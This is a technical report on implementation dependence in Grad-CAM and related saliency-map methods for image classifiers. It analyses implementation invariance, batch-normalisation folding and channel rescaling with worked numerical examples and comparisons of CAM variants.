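# Implementation dependence in Grad-CAM and in input-based attribution

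## Saliency maps, hidden layers and networks that compute the same function

A saliency map, or attribution, scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to one output of a model. Software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the image. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a widely used method for making these maps for image classifiers. It builds the map from the activations of a hidden layer, which are numbers the network computes between the input pixels and the output. Two networks can give the same output for every image but have different activations, so Grad-CAM can produce different maps for them. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect.

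### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier can be described as a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number per class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes the GoogLeNet classifier this way, with a function from the 224 × 224 × 3 pixel values to a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The notation leaves out GoogLeNet's 22 layers. *Why do CNNs excel at feature extraction?* (2023) uses separate symbols for the network, with its filters and weights, and the classification function that the network computes. Most of the dispute over Grad-CAM is about whether an explanation describes the network or the function.

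Inside, a convolutional network is a stack of layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Each filter produces one channel of the layer's output, and the grid of activations in that channel for a given image is a feature map. Most networks then apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives a single value of a feature map as

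$$a_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^\top x_{i,j} + b_k,\ 0),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch of input at position $(i,j)$, $w_k$ is the $k$-th filter and $b_k$ its bias. The next layer takes the whole stack of feature maps as its input. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small window. By the last convolutional layer of VGG, a much-studied classifier, the grid is down to 14 by 14, and each cell depends on a large patch of the original image.

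Many networks also insert a normalisation step between the convolution and the ReLU. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. During training the step rescales each feature map by the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so an activation depends partly on which other images happen to be in the batch. That would be undesirable in a finished classifier, whose output should depend on its input alone. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy therefore put fixed statistics in place of the batch statistics, which leaves

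$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\; x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At inference, when the trained network classifies new images, everything except $x$ is constant, so batch normalisation multiplies every value in a feature map by one fixed number and adds another.

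AlexNet and VGG convert the last feature maps into class scores with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers are large. One weight matrix in a small version of VGG is 25,088 by 4,096, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. The average retains how strongly a channel responded but not where it responded. Both methods produce a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

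Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two networks can therefore have the same probabilities but different scores, so "the same output" is ambiguous unless the type of output is specified. From here on, it means the same class scores, because Grad-CAM starts from the class score.

### How Grad-CAM builds its map

Grad-CAM descends from an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised CAM for networks that end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. In such a network the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps. Writing $A_k(i,j)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ for the weight that connects the channel to the class, and leaving out the bias and the division by the number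 of positions, as Zhou and colleagues do, one can swap the order of the two sums:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j).$$

The inner sum on the right gives one number for each position of the grid. The class activation map is this grid of numbers enlarged to the size of the image. The numbers add up to the class score, so the map involves no approximation.

Many networks did not end this way. Zhou and colleagues cut the fully connected layers off AlexNet and VGG and the last several layers off GoogLeNet. They added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, then the pooling and the linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet images. After these changes, VGG's top-scoring class was wrong for 33.4% of validation images, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and two extra convolutional layers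 lowered it to 44.9%. The resulting maps also describe the rebuilt network, not the one that the user wanted to understand.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to rebuild the network by computing the weights from derivatives. The user supplies a trained network, an image, a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last. The computation has five steps.

1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps $A_k$ of the chosen layer, together with the class score $y$ before softmax.
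2. Compute, by backpropagation, the derivative of $y$ with respect to every activation in those feature maps. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that one activation changed slightly.
3. Average the derivatives of each channel over its $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}.$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

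$$L(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

5. Enlarge $L$ to the size of the image by interpolation.

In a toy example, a network has two feature maps, each a 2 by 2 grid. The first has an activation of 4 in the top left corner, the second has an activation of 2 in the bottom right corner, and all other values are zero. The class score is twice the average of the first map minus twice the average of the second, or 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The derivative of the score is 0.5 for every activation in the first map and −0.5 for every activation in the second, so the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted sum of the maps is 2 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right, and these values add up to the score of 1. The ReLU then sets the −1 to zero, so the final map adds up to 2 instead of 1.

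Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the evidence for a class, since they thought negative positions probably belonged to other objects in the image. Removing it raised the error rate in an ImageNet object-localization test from 59.65% to 74.98%. These are good reasons to use the ReLU for locating an object, but weaker ones for explaining the score, because the negative positions also contributed to it.

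The Grad-CAM paper uses the last convolutional layer. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers lose information about position, so the last convolutional layer should offer the best compromise. In the paper's tests, the maps got worse at shallower layers. But the formula doesn't specify a layer, and choosing a different one will generally produce a different map.

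The toy network ends in pooling and one linear layer, so CAM applies to it too. In any network of that kind, the derivative is the same at every position of a channel, and Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor of $1/Z$. That factor disappears when software rescales the map for display, so the two methods then differ only in Grad-CAM's ReLU. With several fully connected layers on top, as in VGG, the derivatives can differ from position to position and from image to image. Step 3 averages out the differences between positions, so Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. The exact accounting that justified CAM does not hold for Grad-CAM in general. But Grad-CAM works without retraining on almost any convolutional network, including ones that write captions or answer questions about pictures, because $y$ can be any differentiable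 output.

### Functional equivalence and implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their implementations. A network's implementation is its layers, weights and order of operations. For an image classifier, "all inputs" includes every possible array of pixel values, even ones that look like noise, so agreeing on every photograph in a test set is not enough to make two classifiers functionally equivalent.

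Their example needs only two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ are functionally equivalent, although $f$ subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and $g$ subtracts it before. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. If $x_1$ is below 1, the expression inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

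When $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. A small increase in $x_1$ raises both outputs equally, and a small increase in $x_2$ lowers both equally. But the hidden unit that receives $x_1$ has an activation of 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$. The derivative of the output with respect to that unit is 1 in both networks. A method that multiplies activations by derivatives, as Grad-CAM does with whole feature maps, therefore gives the unit a score of 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$.

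Implementation invariance is the requirement that functionally equivalent networks receive identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it as one of two axioms that every attribution method should satisfy, having stated the idea less formally in a paper the year before. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) gives it as a formula, in which if $f_1(x) = f_2(x)$ for every $x$, then an attribution method $A$ must satisfy $(A[f_1](x))_j = (A[f_2](x))_j$ for every component $j$ of the input. The survey adds that the requirement extends easily to explanations that are not attributions. A Grad-CAM map has a value for every pixel once it is enlarged to the input's size, so the formula applies to it directly.

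A method violates the axiom if it gives different maps for the same image on even one pair of equivalent networks. The axiom does not cover how much the maps differ between networks that people actually train, which is an empirical question.

### What different methods read

Attribution methods fall into three families according to the information they use. Layer-based methods, which include CAM, Grad-CAM and many variants, build the map from the activations of a chosen hidden layer. The variants mostly change the channel weights. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual maps of this family as attributions to an intermediate layer, enlarged to image resolution. Its comparison of methods lists Grad-CAM as "layer-dependent" under implementation invariance.

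Input-based methods use only the model's outputs, or the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the input. Occlusion, the simplest, covers a patch of the image, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score falls. Other methods take the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels or, like integrated gradients, accumulate such gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Wherever a function's derivative exists, it depends only on the function, even though software computes it by working backwards through the hidden layers. Networks that compute the same function therefore receive the same map, provided the patch size, baseline and other settings are held fixed.

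Rule-based backpropagation also attributes the output to pixels, but it passes credit back through the layers using special rules instead of the ordinary derivative. The main examples are DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Sundararajan and colleagues report that both give $f$ and $g$ different attributions. Sarpong and Commey list both methods, under their standard rules, as implementation invariant, which is hard to reconcile with this counterexample.

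Readers therefore need to know how a method computed a heat map to tell whether the map depends only on the network's function or also on its implementation. For VGG, a Grad-CAM map consists of 196 values from a hidden layer, stretched over 50,176 pixels. A DeepLIFT map has a separate score for every pixel but can still change with the implementation.

There are three competing positions on this dependence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan hold that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the input features, so it should depend only on the function the network computes. Defenders of layer-based methods can reply that people train and use a particular network, and that its hidden layers carry information about what is in the image and where, which an explanation may legitimately use. A third position, in line with Sarpong and Commey's claim that no attribution method is free of assumptions,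 is that input-based methods avoid depending on the implementation only by depending on other things, such as the choice of baseline.

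## How a Grad-CAM map changes while the output stays the same

Grad-CAM's formula determines what its maps depend on, and the result is compatible with all three positions on what an explanation should depend on. Some changes to a network's implementation that preserve the class scores also preserve the map, while others alter it. The derivations and numerical examples below that have no cited source were worked out for this report from published formulas.

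### Splitting the network at the chosen layer

One can cut a network in two at the layer that Grad-CAM reads. Call everything up to and including that layer $g$, and everything after it $h$. Then

$$f(x) = h(g(x)), \qquad A = g(x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $A$ is the stack of feature maps and $f(x)$ is the class score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, split a convolutional network the same way in order to analyse Grad-CAM. For the last convolutional layer of VGG, $g$ turns an image into 512 grids of 14 by 14 activations, and $h$ turns those 100,352 numbers into a score.

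Grad-CAM's channel weights $a_k$ are averages of derivatives of $h$, and its feature maps $A_k$ are the output of $g$. So Grad-CAM is a function of the pair $(g, h)$, and many pairs give the same $f$. To make a new pair, take any reversible operation $T$ on the feature maps, apply it at the end of $g$ and undo it at the start of $h$. The new parts are $g' = T \circ g$ and $h' = h \circ T^{-1}$, and for every image

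$$h'(g'(x)) = h\big(T^{-1}(T(g(x)))\big) = h(g(x)) = f(x).$$

In the same way, two weather programs can display identical Celsius temperatures even though one stores them in Celsius and the other stores them in Fahrenheit and converts them for display. Anyone who reads the stored values will see different numbers.

Moving the cut to another layer of the same network also produces a new pair for the same $f$, because it shifts some operations from $h$ to $g$. A map's dependence on the chosen layer is therefore closely related to its dependence on the implementation. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) make this connection in one line of *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, writing that gradient-based CAM methods break implementation invariance because they are sensitive to the layer.

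Hidden layers have a great deal of this freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked it out for networks with two linear layers, which compute $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$ but leaves the output the same. To show how loosely the task constrains the hidden layer, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve the task perfectly while making the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

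Whether the Grad-CAM map changes depends on what $T$ does, so Grad-CAM maps are not equally arbitrary.

### Reordering, rescaling and mixing channels

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes to a network's weights that do not change the function it computes. One is to swap two filters in a layer and make the matching swap in the next layer. This leaves the Grad-CAM map unchanged, because Grad-CAM adds up its weighted feature maps and the order of addition does not matter.

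Rescaling a channel by a positive number also leaves the output unchanged. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so one can multiply a filter and its bias by $c$ and divide by $c$ the weights that the next layer applies to that channel. Han and colleagues describe the related case of a layer followed by batch normalisation, which cancels the factor. Rescaling also has practical uses. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) mentions a method that balances the weights across a network before rounding them to low-precision integers.

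Rescaling leaves the Grad-CAM map unchanged because the channel's weight shrinks as its activations grow. If the new activations are $A'_k = cA_k$, then a small change in $A'_k$ has only $1/c$ of the effect on the score that the same change in $A_k$ had. Every derivative for the channel is divided by $c$, so the average is too, and

$$a'_k A'_k = \frac{a_k}{c}\, cA_k = a_k A_k.$$

In the toy network of the previous section, channel 1 had an activation of 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5. Doubling the channel gives an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.25, and the product is 2 in both cases.

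The same cancellation works for mixtures of channels. Suppose that each new channel is a weighted combination of the old ones, with the same combination at every position. Writing $A(i,j)$ for the column of activations at one position and $M$ for an invertible matrix, the new activations are $A'(i,j) = M A(i,j)$. The derivatives with respect to them are the old derivatives multiplied by the inverse transpose of $M$. Since $M$ is the same everywhere, averaging over positions gives $a' = (M^{-1})^\top a$, and

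$$a'^\top A'(i,j) = a^\top M^{-1} M A(i,j) = a^\top A(i,j).$$

Reordering and rescaling channels are special cases of mixing them. Reordering or positive rescaling gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a ReLU, but most other mixtures do not. A network that mixes its channels in one of these other ways after a ReLU therefore needs an extra linear step to mix them and another to undo the mixing. Each step can be a 1 by 1 convolution.

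The matrix $Q$ in Braun and colleagues' networks is a mixture of this kind. It can change the hidden activations almost arbitrarily, but the product of the output weights and the activations stays the same. Showing that two networks have very different hidden activations therefore does not show that their Grad-CAM maps differ.

### Adding a constant

Now let the network add a number $b_k$ to every activation in channel $k$ and subtract it again in $h$. The derivatives do not change, because shifting a quantity does not affect how strongly the score responds to it. The weights $a_k$ therefore stay the same, and the weighted sum of the feature maps becomes

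$$\sum_k a_k\big(A_k(i,j) + b_k\big) = \sum_k a_k A_k(i,j) + \sum_k a_k b_k.$$

The last term is one number, added at every position. It can vary from image to image, since the weights can.

In the toy network, the weighted sum was 2 in the top left, −1 in the bottom right and 0 in the other two corners. Adding 2 to every activation in channel 1 raises the score by 4, and subtracting 4 at the end brings it back to 1. Channel 1 has a weight of 0.5, so the change adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the weighted sum in every corner. The sum is now 3 in the top left, 0 in the bottom right and 1 in the other two corners. After the ReLU, the original map highlights only the top left. The new map also highlights the top right and bottom left, at a third of the brightness, although both channels had zero activation there in the original network.

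The map changes because the final ReLU keeps positive values as evidence for the class and removes negative values as evidence against it. Adding a constant changes the sign of some values but not the differences between positions. If software left out the ReLU and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, the constant would have no effect, and both versions of the toy network would give 1 in the top left, 0 in the bottom right and 0.33 elsewhere. But the rescaled map would no longer separate positive from negative contributions, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the ReLU made object localization much worse.

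Temperature conversion involves both kinds of change. Multiplying by 1.8 would leave a Grad-CAM map alone, whereas adding 32 could alter it.

A nonlinear $T$ generally alters the map as well. Suppose one channel has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, and the score is their sum. Grad-CAM gives the positions brightnesses of 1 and 0.25. If the network squares the activations and later takes their square roots, the activations become 16 and 1, with derivatives of 0.125 and 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average derivative, so the brightnesses become 1 and 0.0625. Image classifiers do not normally contain such steps, but they do contain many constants, as biases and as shifts in normalisation layers.

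### Rearranging positions and removing layers

If a network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, moving the activations around the grid before pooling doesn't change its scores. For example, flipping the last feature maps from left to right just before pooling leaves every average unchanged, and therefore every class score. The channel weights also stay the same, because the derivatives are equal at all positions in a channel. So a Grad-CAM map computed from the flipped layer is a mirror image of the original. If the original map highlights a cat on the left of the photograph, the new map highlights the right side.

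This happens in the same networks for which CAM accounts exactly for the score. Without the final ReLU, the values of the flipped map still add up to the score, apart from the bias, so checking the total would not reveal the flip. Anyone who enlarges the grid and lays it over a photograph has to assume that a cell's place in the grid matches its place in the image. This assumption usually works because ordinary convolution and pooling layers keep the two roughly aligned, but the function from images to scores does not guarantee it.

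Fully connected layers permit the same rearrangement, because one can reorder the columns of the weight matrix to match. They also permit changes that pooling would not, since they have a separate weight for every position. For example, if a channel has activations of 2 and 2 at two positions and the score is their sum, 4, Grad-CAM gives both positions a value of 2. Multiplying only the first activation by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 changes the activations to 8 and 2 and the derivatives to 0.25 and 1, but the score is still 4. Grad-CAM then multiplies both activations by the average derivative, 0.625, and gives 5 and 1.25, so the first position now appears to contribute four times as much as the second.

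HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of the channel's average:

$$L_{\mathrm{HiRes}}(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial h}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\, A_k(i,j).$$

HiResCAM gives both positions a value of 2 before and after the change. It avoids this form of dependence because it doesn't take the average, but it still uses the hidden activations, so flipping the grid also flips its map.

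Some ways of rewriting a network remove the layer chosen for Grad-CAM. Braun and colleagues note that any network made only of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear transformation, so its hidden layers can be merged into one without changing the output. A convolution is also linear, and one could replace it with a large matrix that acts on a plain list of numbers, which need not be arranged in channels or a grid. Grad-CAM then has no feature maps to average over, so only the original network has a Grad-CAM map, even though both networks give the same score for every image.

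These changes can also be deliberate. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered networks so that their Grad-CAM maps changed while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

### Folding a normalisation layer

Batch-normalisation folding is a routine example, unlike the contrived flipped grid. At inference, the normalisation step multiplies each feature map by a fixed number $s$ and adds a fixed number $t$. A convolution with weights $W$ and bias $b$ followed by this step computes $s(Wx + b) + t$, as does a single convolution with weights $sW$ and bias $sb + t$. Engineers therefore fold the step into the convolution before deploying a network to make it faster.

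On a small Intel processor, Yvinec and colleagues found that the standard folding procedure cut the running time of ResNet-110, a classifier with 110 layers, by 49%. Their own procedure, which can fold more of the normalisation layers, cut it by 54%. In a test on small example networks with 1,000 outputs, folding changed the outputs by at most a millionth in total. They attribute this change to numerical approximation, since the original and folded networks are mathematically identical.

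The effect on Grad-CAM depends on where the user reads the activations. In an example network with one channel and four positions, the convolution outputs 3, 1, −1 and −3. Normalisation adds 2 to each value, and the results pass through a ReLU, an average over the positions and a linear layer with a weight of 1. In the folded network, the convolution adds the 2. The maps below are scaled to a maximum of 1.

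| | Before folding | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the convolution | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 5, 3, 1, −1 |
| Output of the normalisation step | 5, 3, 1, −1 | no such step |
| Output of the ReLU | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Class score | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Grad-CAM at the convolution's output | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 |
| HiResCAM at the convolution's output | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 |
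| Grad-CAM at the ReLU's output | 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 |

The ReLU lets the first three positions through and blocks the fourth, so in both networks the derivative of the score with respect to the convolution's output is 0.25 at the first three positions and 0 at the fourth. Grad-CAM multiplies the convolution's output by the average of these derivatives, 0.1875. Before folding, the products are 0.5625, 0.1875 and two negative values, which Grad-CAM's ReLU sets to zero. After folding, they are 0.9375, 0.5625, 0.1875 and one negative value. The third position contributes to the score in both networks but appears only in the map computed after folding.

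In general, folding combines a rescaling by $s$ with a shift by a constant $t$. The rescaling has no effect on Grad-CAM because the derivatives compensate for it. The shift adds $\sum_k a_k t_k$ to the weighted sum of the feature maps. In this example, the shift adds 0.1875 × 2 = 0.375, the difference between 0.9375 and 0.5625.

HiResCAM changes for a related reason. The shift adds 0.5 wherever the ReLU is active and nothing elsewhere, so folding changes HiResCAM's values from 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and 0 to 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their sum rises from 0.75 to 2.25, which is the full score.

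A result from Fu and colleagues explains the missing 1.5. They prove that in a network whose only nonlinear activation function is the ReLU, the class score equals the sum of a layer's activations, each multiplied by the score's derivative with respect to it, plus a term from the biases in later layers. Before folding, the 2 that normalisation adds belongs to a later layer, so the map leaves out its contribution of 0.25 × 2 at each of three positions, or 1.5 in total. Folding moves the 2 into the convolution, so the map now includes that contribution, although its size has not changed.

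Fu and colleagues measured the bias term on 1,000 images at the last spatial layers of five classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101, and found that on average it was small compared with the class score. This suggests that cutting the network at those layers leaves little of the score unattributed, but it does not bound the effect of cutting between a convolution and its normalisation step.

The last row of the table shows the easiest way to avoid the problem. The output of the ReLU is the same in both networks, so a map computed from it stays the same after folding. CAM methods usually use such a layer, according to Fu and colleagues, and the diagram of the method by Selvaraju and colleagues shows the gradient flowing back to "rectified" feature maps, meaning maps that have passed through a ReLU. But someone who asks software for "the last convolutional layer" may accidentally get the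 raw output of the convolution, which differs between the folded and the original network.

Using activations from after the ReLU does not always remove the dependence on implementation. In the two-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the hidden activations that differ between the two networks, 3 and 2, are already ReLU outputs.

The order of the layers matters too. Some networks normalise after the ReLU, and Yvinec and colleagues describe how to fold this normalisation into the next layer. The last layer before pooling outputs the normalised values in the original network and the ReLU values in the folded one. The two sets of values differ by a scale factor and an added constant.

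Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, allow further variation. When the procedure by Yvinec and colleagues folds a normalisation step in such a network, it can change the activations that several branches share, then undo the change in the branches that did not need it. In one of their examples, the values at a shared point become the normalised values, and a layer on another branch applies the inverse to recover the old ones. An ordinary optimisation tool can thus insert a $T$ and a $T^{-1}$. One remedy for differences of this kind is canonisation, which converts every network to a standard form before a map is computed.

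### Variants of Grad-CAM under rescaling

Grad-CAM's indifference to the scale of a channel is a property of its particular weights, and some of its successors lose it.

Grad-CAM++ counts only positive derivatives and gives each position its own factor. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, give the formula that most implementations use, which is equivalent to

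$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\sum_{p,q}A_k(p,q)}$$

wherever the derivative is not zero. Rescaling a channel by $c$ multiplies the sum of its activations by $c$ and divides the derivative by $c$, so $\alpha_k$ stays the same. The weight $w_k$ is divided by $c$, which cancels the growth of the activations. Grad-CAM++ therefore survives positive rescaling.

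In practice the factor $\alpha_k$ has little effect. Lerma and Lucas found that it ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53 for a sample image in VGG-16, after excluding outliers, and was also close to a half across 10,000 images. A constant factor of a half disappears when software rescales the map, so Grad-CAM++ nearly reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives set to zero. Lerma and Lucas also found software that sets these derivatives to zero but whose output is still labelled Grad-CAM.

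Discarding negative derivatives can make a map change under rewrites that leave Grad-CAM's map the same. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 and a derivative of −1 at some position, and a rewritten network reverses the channel's sign and reverses it back later. The new activation is −2 and the new derivative is 1, so the channel contributes −2 to the Grad-CAM map in both networks. With a method that discards negative derivatives, it contributes 0 in the original network and −2 in the rewritten one.

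XGrad-CAM, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, averages the derivatives of a channel with more weight on positions where the channel is more active:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_k(i,j)}{\sum_{p,q}A_k(p,q)}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}.$$

The XGrad-CAM weight is designed to make the map nearly meet two conditions: its values should add up to the class score, and each channel's share should equal the fall in the score when that channel is set to zero. Rescaling a channel does not change the fraction in the formula, so the XGrad-CAM map stays unchanged for the same reason as the Grad-CAM map.

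LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and drops the negative derivatives. According to *MetaCAM* (2023), it is meant to recover fine detail lost in the coarse maps of the final layers. Its map also stays the same under positive rescaling, because the factor cancels separately at each position.

Other variants avoid derivatives. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) computes a channel's weight from the class score in a forward pass. The method enlarges the channel's feature map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier on the result. Multiplying the channel by 10 doesn't change the rescaled map, so the masked image and the weight stay the same. But the final map multiplies that weight by activations that are ten times larger, so the channel counts for ten times as much.

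Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed in response to criticism of gradient-based methods, weights a channel by how far the class score falls when the channel is set to zero. Fu and colleagues report that the original version in effect divides this fall by the class score. Consider a network with two channels and two positions, whose feature maps are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The network averages each map and multiplies both averages by 1, so the class score is 2 + 2 = 4. Setting either channel to zero lowers the score by 2, which gives each a weight of 2/4 = 0.5. The map is

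$$0.5 \times (4, 0) + 0.5 \times (0, 4) = (2, 2).$$

Multiplying channel 1 by 10 and its pooled weight by 0.1 changes the feature maps to (40, 0) and (0, 4) but leaves the score at 4. Removing either channel still lowers the score by 2, so the ablation weights remain 0.5 and the map becomes (20, 2). The left position, previously equal to the right, now has ten times its value. Grad-CAM gives (2, 2) for both networks, because its weight for channel 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

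Dividing the fall in the score by the sum of the channel's activations, as Fu and colleagues do in their own experiments, fixes this. The weights for channel 1 are then 2/4 = 0.5 before the change and 2/40 = 0.05 after it, and the map stays at (2, 2). The choice of divisor therefore determines whether Ablation-CAM depends on a channel's scale, and a user of the software might never see that choice.

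Eigen-CAM does not use the class score. *MetaCAM* describes it as computing the principal components of the feature maps, the directions in which the activations vary most. For raw activations, with no mean subtracted, the leading component of the maps (4, 0) and (0, 5) is channel 2 alone, so the Eigen-CAM map highlights the right position. Multiplying channel 1 by 10 makes channel 1 the leading component, and the map highlights the left position instead.

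The table covers two kinds of change. The mixing column shows whether the map stays the same for every invertible mixture of channels, including those that reverse signs.

| Method | What multiplies an activation | Survives positive rescaling | Survives any mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average derivative of its channel | yes | yes |
| HiResCAM | its own derivative | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted sum of the channel's positive derivatives | yes | no |
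| XGrad-CAM | channel's derivatives, averaged by activation | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | its own derivative, if positive | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM, divided by the channel's sum | fall in the score without the channel | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM, divided by the class score | fall in the score without the channel | no | no |
| Score-CAM | score of the masked image | no | no |
| Eigen-CAM | leading principal component | no | no |

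Avoiding gradients therefore does not make a method less dependent on the implementation. Score-CAM and the original Ablation-CAM give different maps after a change that leaves the Grad-CAM map the same. Derivatives reflect the scale of a channel, so a method that replaces them has to account for that scale in another way, as the version by Fu and colleagues does with its divisor.

### Moving the cut to the input

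If we move the cut to the input, $g$ leaves the image unchanged, $A$ is the array of pixel values, and $h$ is the whole function $f$. Functionally equivalent networks then have the same $A$ and $h$, even if their layers differ, so any method that uses only $A$ and the function $h$ gives the same map for all of them.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain this with the chain rule, by which the derivative of the score with respect to the input is the same whether computed directly or through an intermediate quantity. In the folding example, when $s$ is 1, folding changes neither the derivative with respect to the convolution's output nor how strongly the convolution responds to changes in the pixels, so the pixel gradients agree. For other values of $s$, folding moves the factor from the normalisation step to the convolution, and the product of the derivatives stays the same.

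Grad-CAM's formula is not much use at the input. A colour image has three channels, so averaging the derivatives gives one weight each for red, green and blue. The result would be a greyscale copy of the photograph, with some colours weighted more than others and negative values removed. HiResCAM's formula works better there because it multiplies each pixel value by its own derivative, which is the input-based method called gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients also do not depend on the implementation, because they use only derivatives of the function the network represents.

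If the cut comes after the class score, $A$ is the score itself, which is also the same in all equivalent networks, but a single number has no positions to highlight. Equivalent networks can differ only between the input and the output, and the layers there provide the feature maps Grad-CAM uses, which are both meaningful and laid out on a grid.

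## The case that an attribution should depend only on the function

An attribution method that uses only the image and the function $f$ gives the same map no matter which arrangement of layers computes $f$. Sundararajan and colleagues want every attribution method to have this property because they define attribution as assigning credit for an output to the input features, and this definition does not involve the implementation.

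### The argument from behaviour

Suppose two networks give the same class scores for every possible image. Anyone who changes a photograph, for example by covering a patch, darkening it or blurring it, and records the scores will get the same results from both. If a method gives the two networks different maps, the difference can only reflect how each network is built, because they behave identically. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the same reason for the axiom of implementation invariance, because without it the attributions may carry information about the architecture.

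Implementation dependence can matter even if nobody rewrites a network on purpose. A network often has more weights than it needs, so different settings of the weights can compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training may end at any of these settings, depending for instance on the random initial weights. If an attribution map depended on the setting, it would vary for a reason that doesn't affect any prediction.

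Theories of cost sharing in economics are a precedent for this view. They cover how to divide the cost of a project among its participants, using a function that gives the total cost for any combination of demands. Economists work directly with this function, so its implementation never comes up. Attribution has the same mathematical form, with pixels in place of participants and the change in the score in place of the cost.

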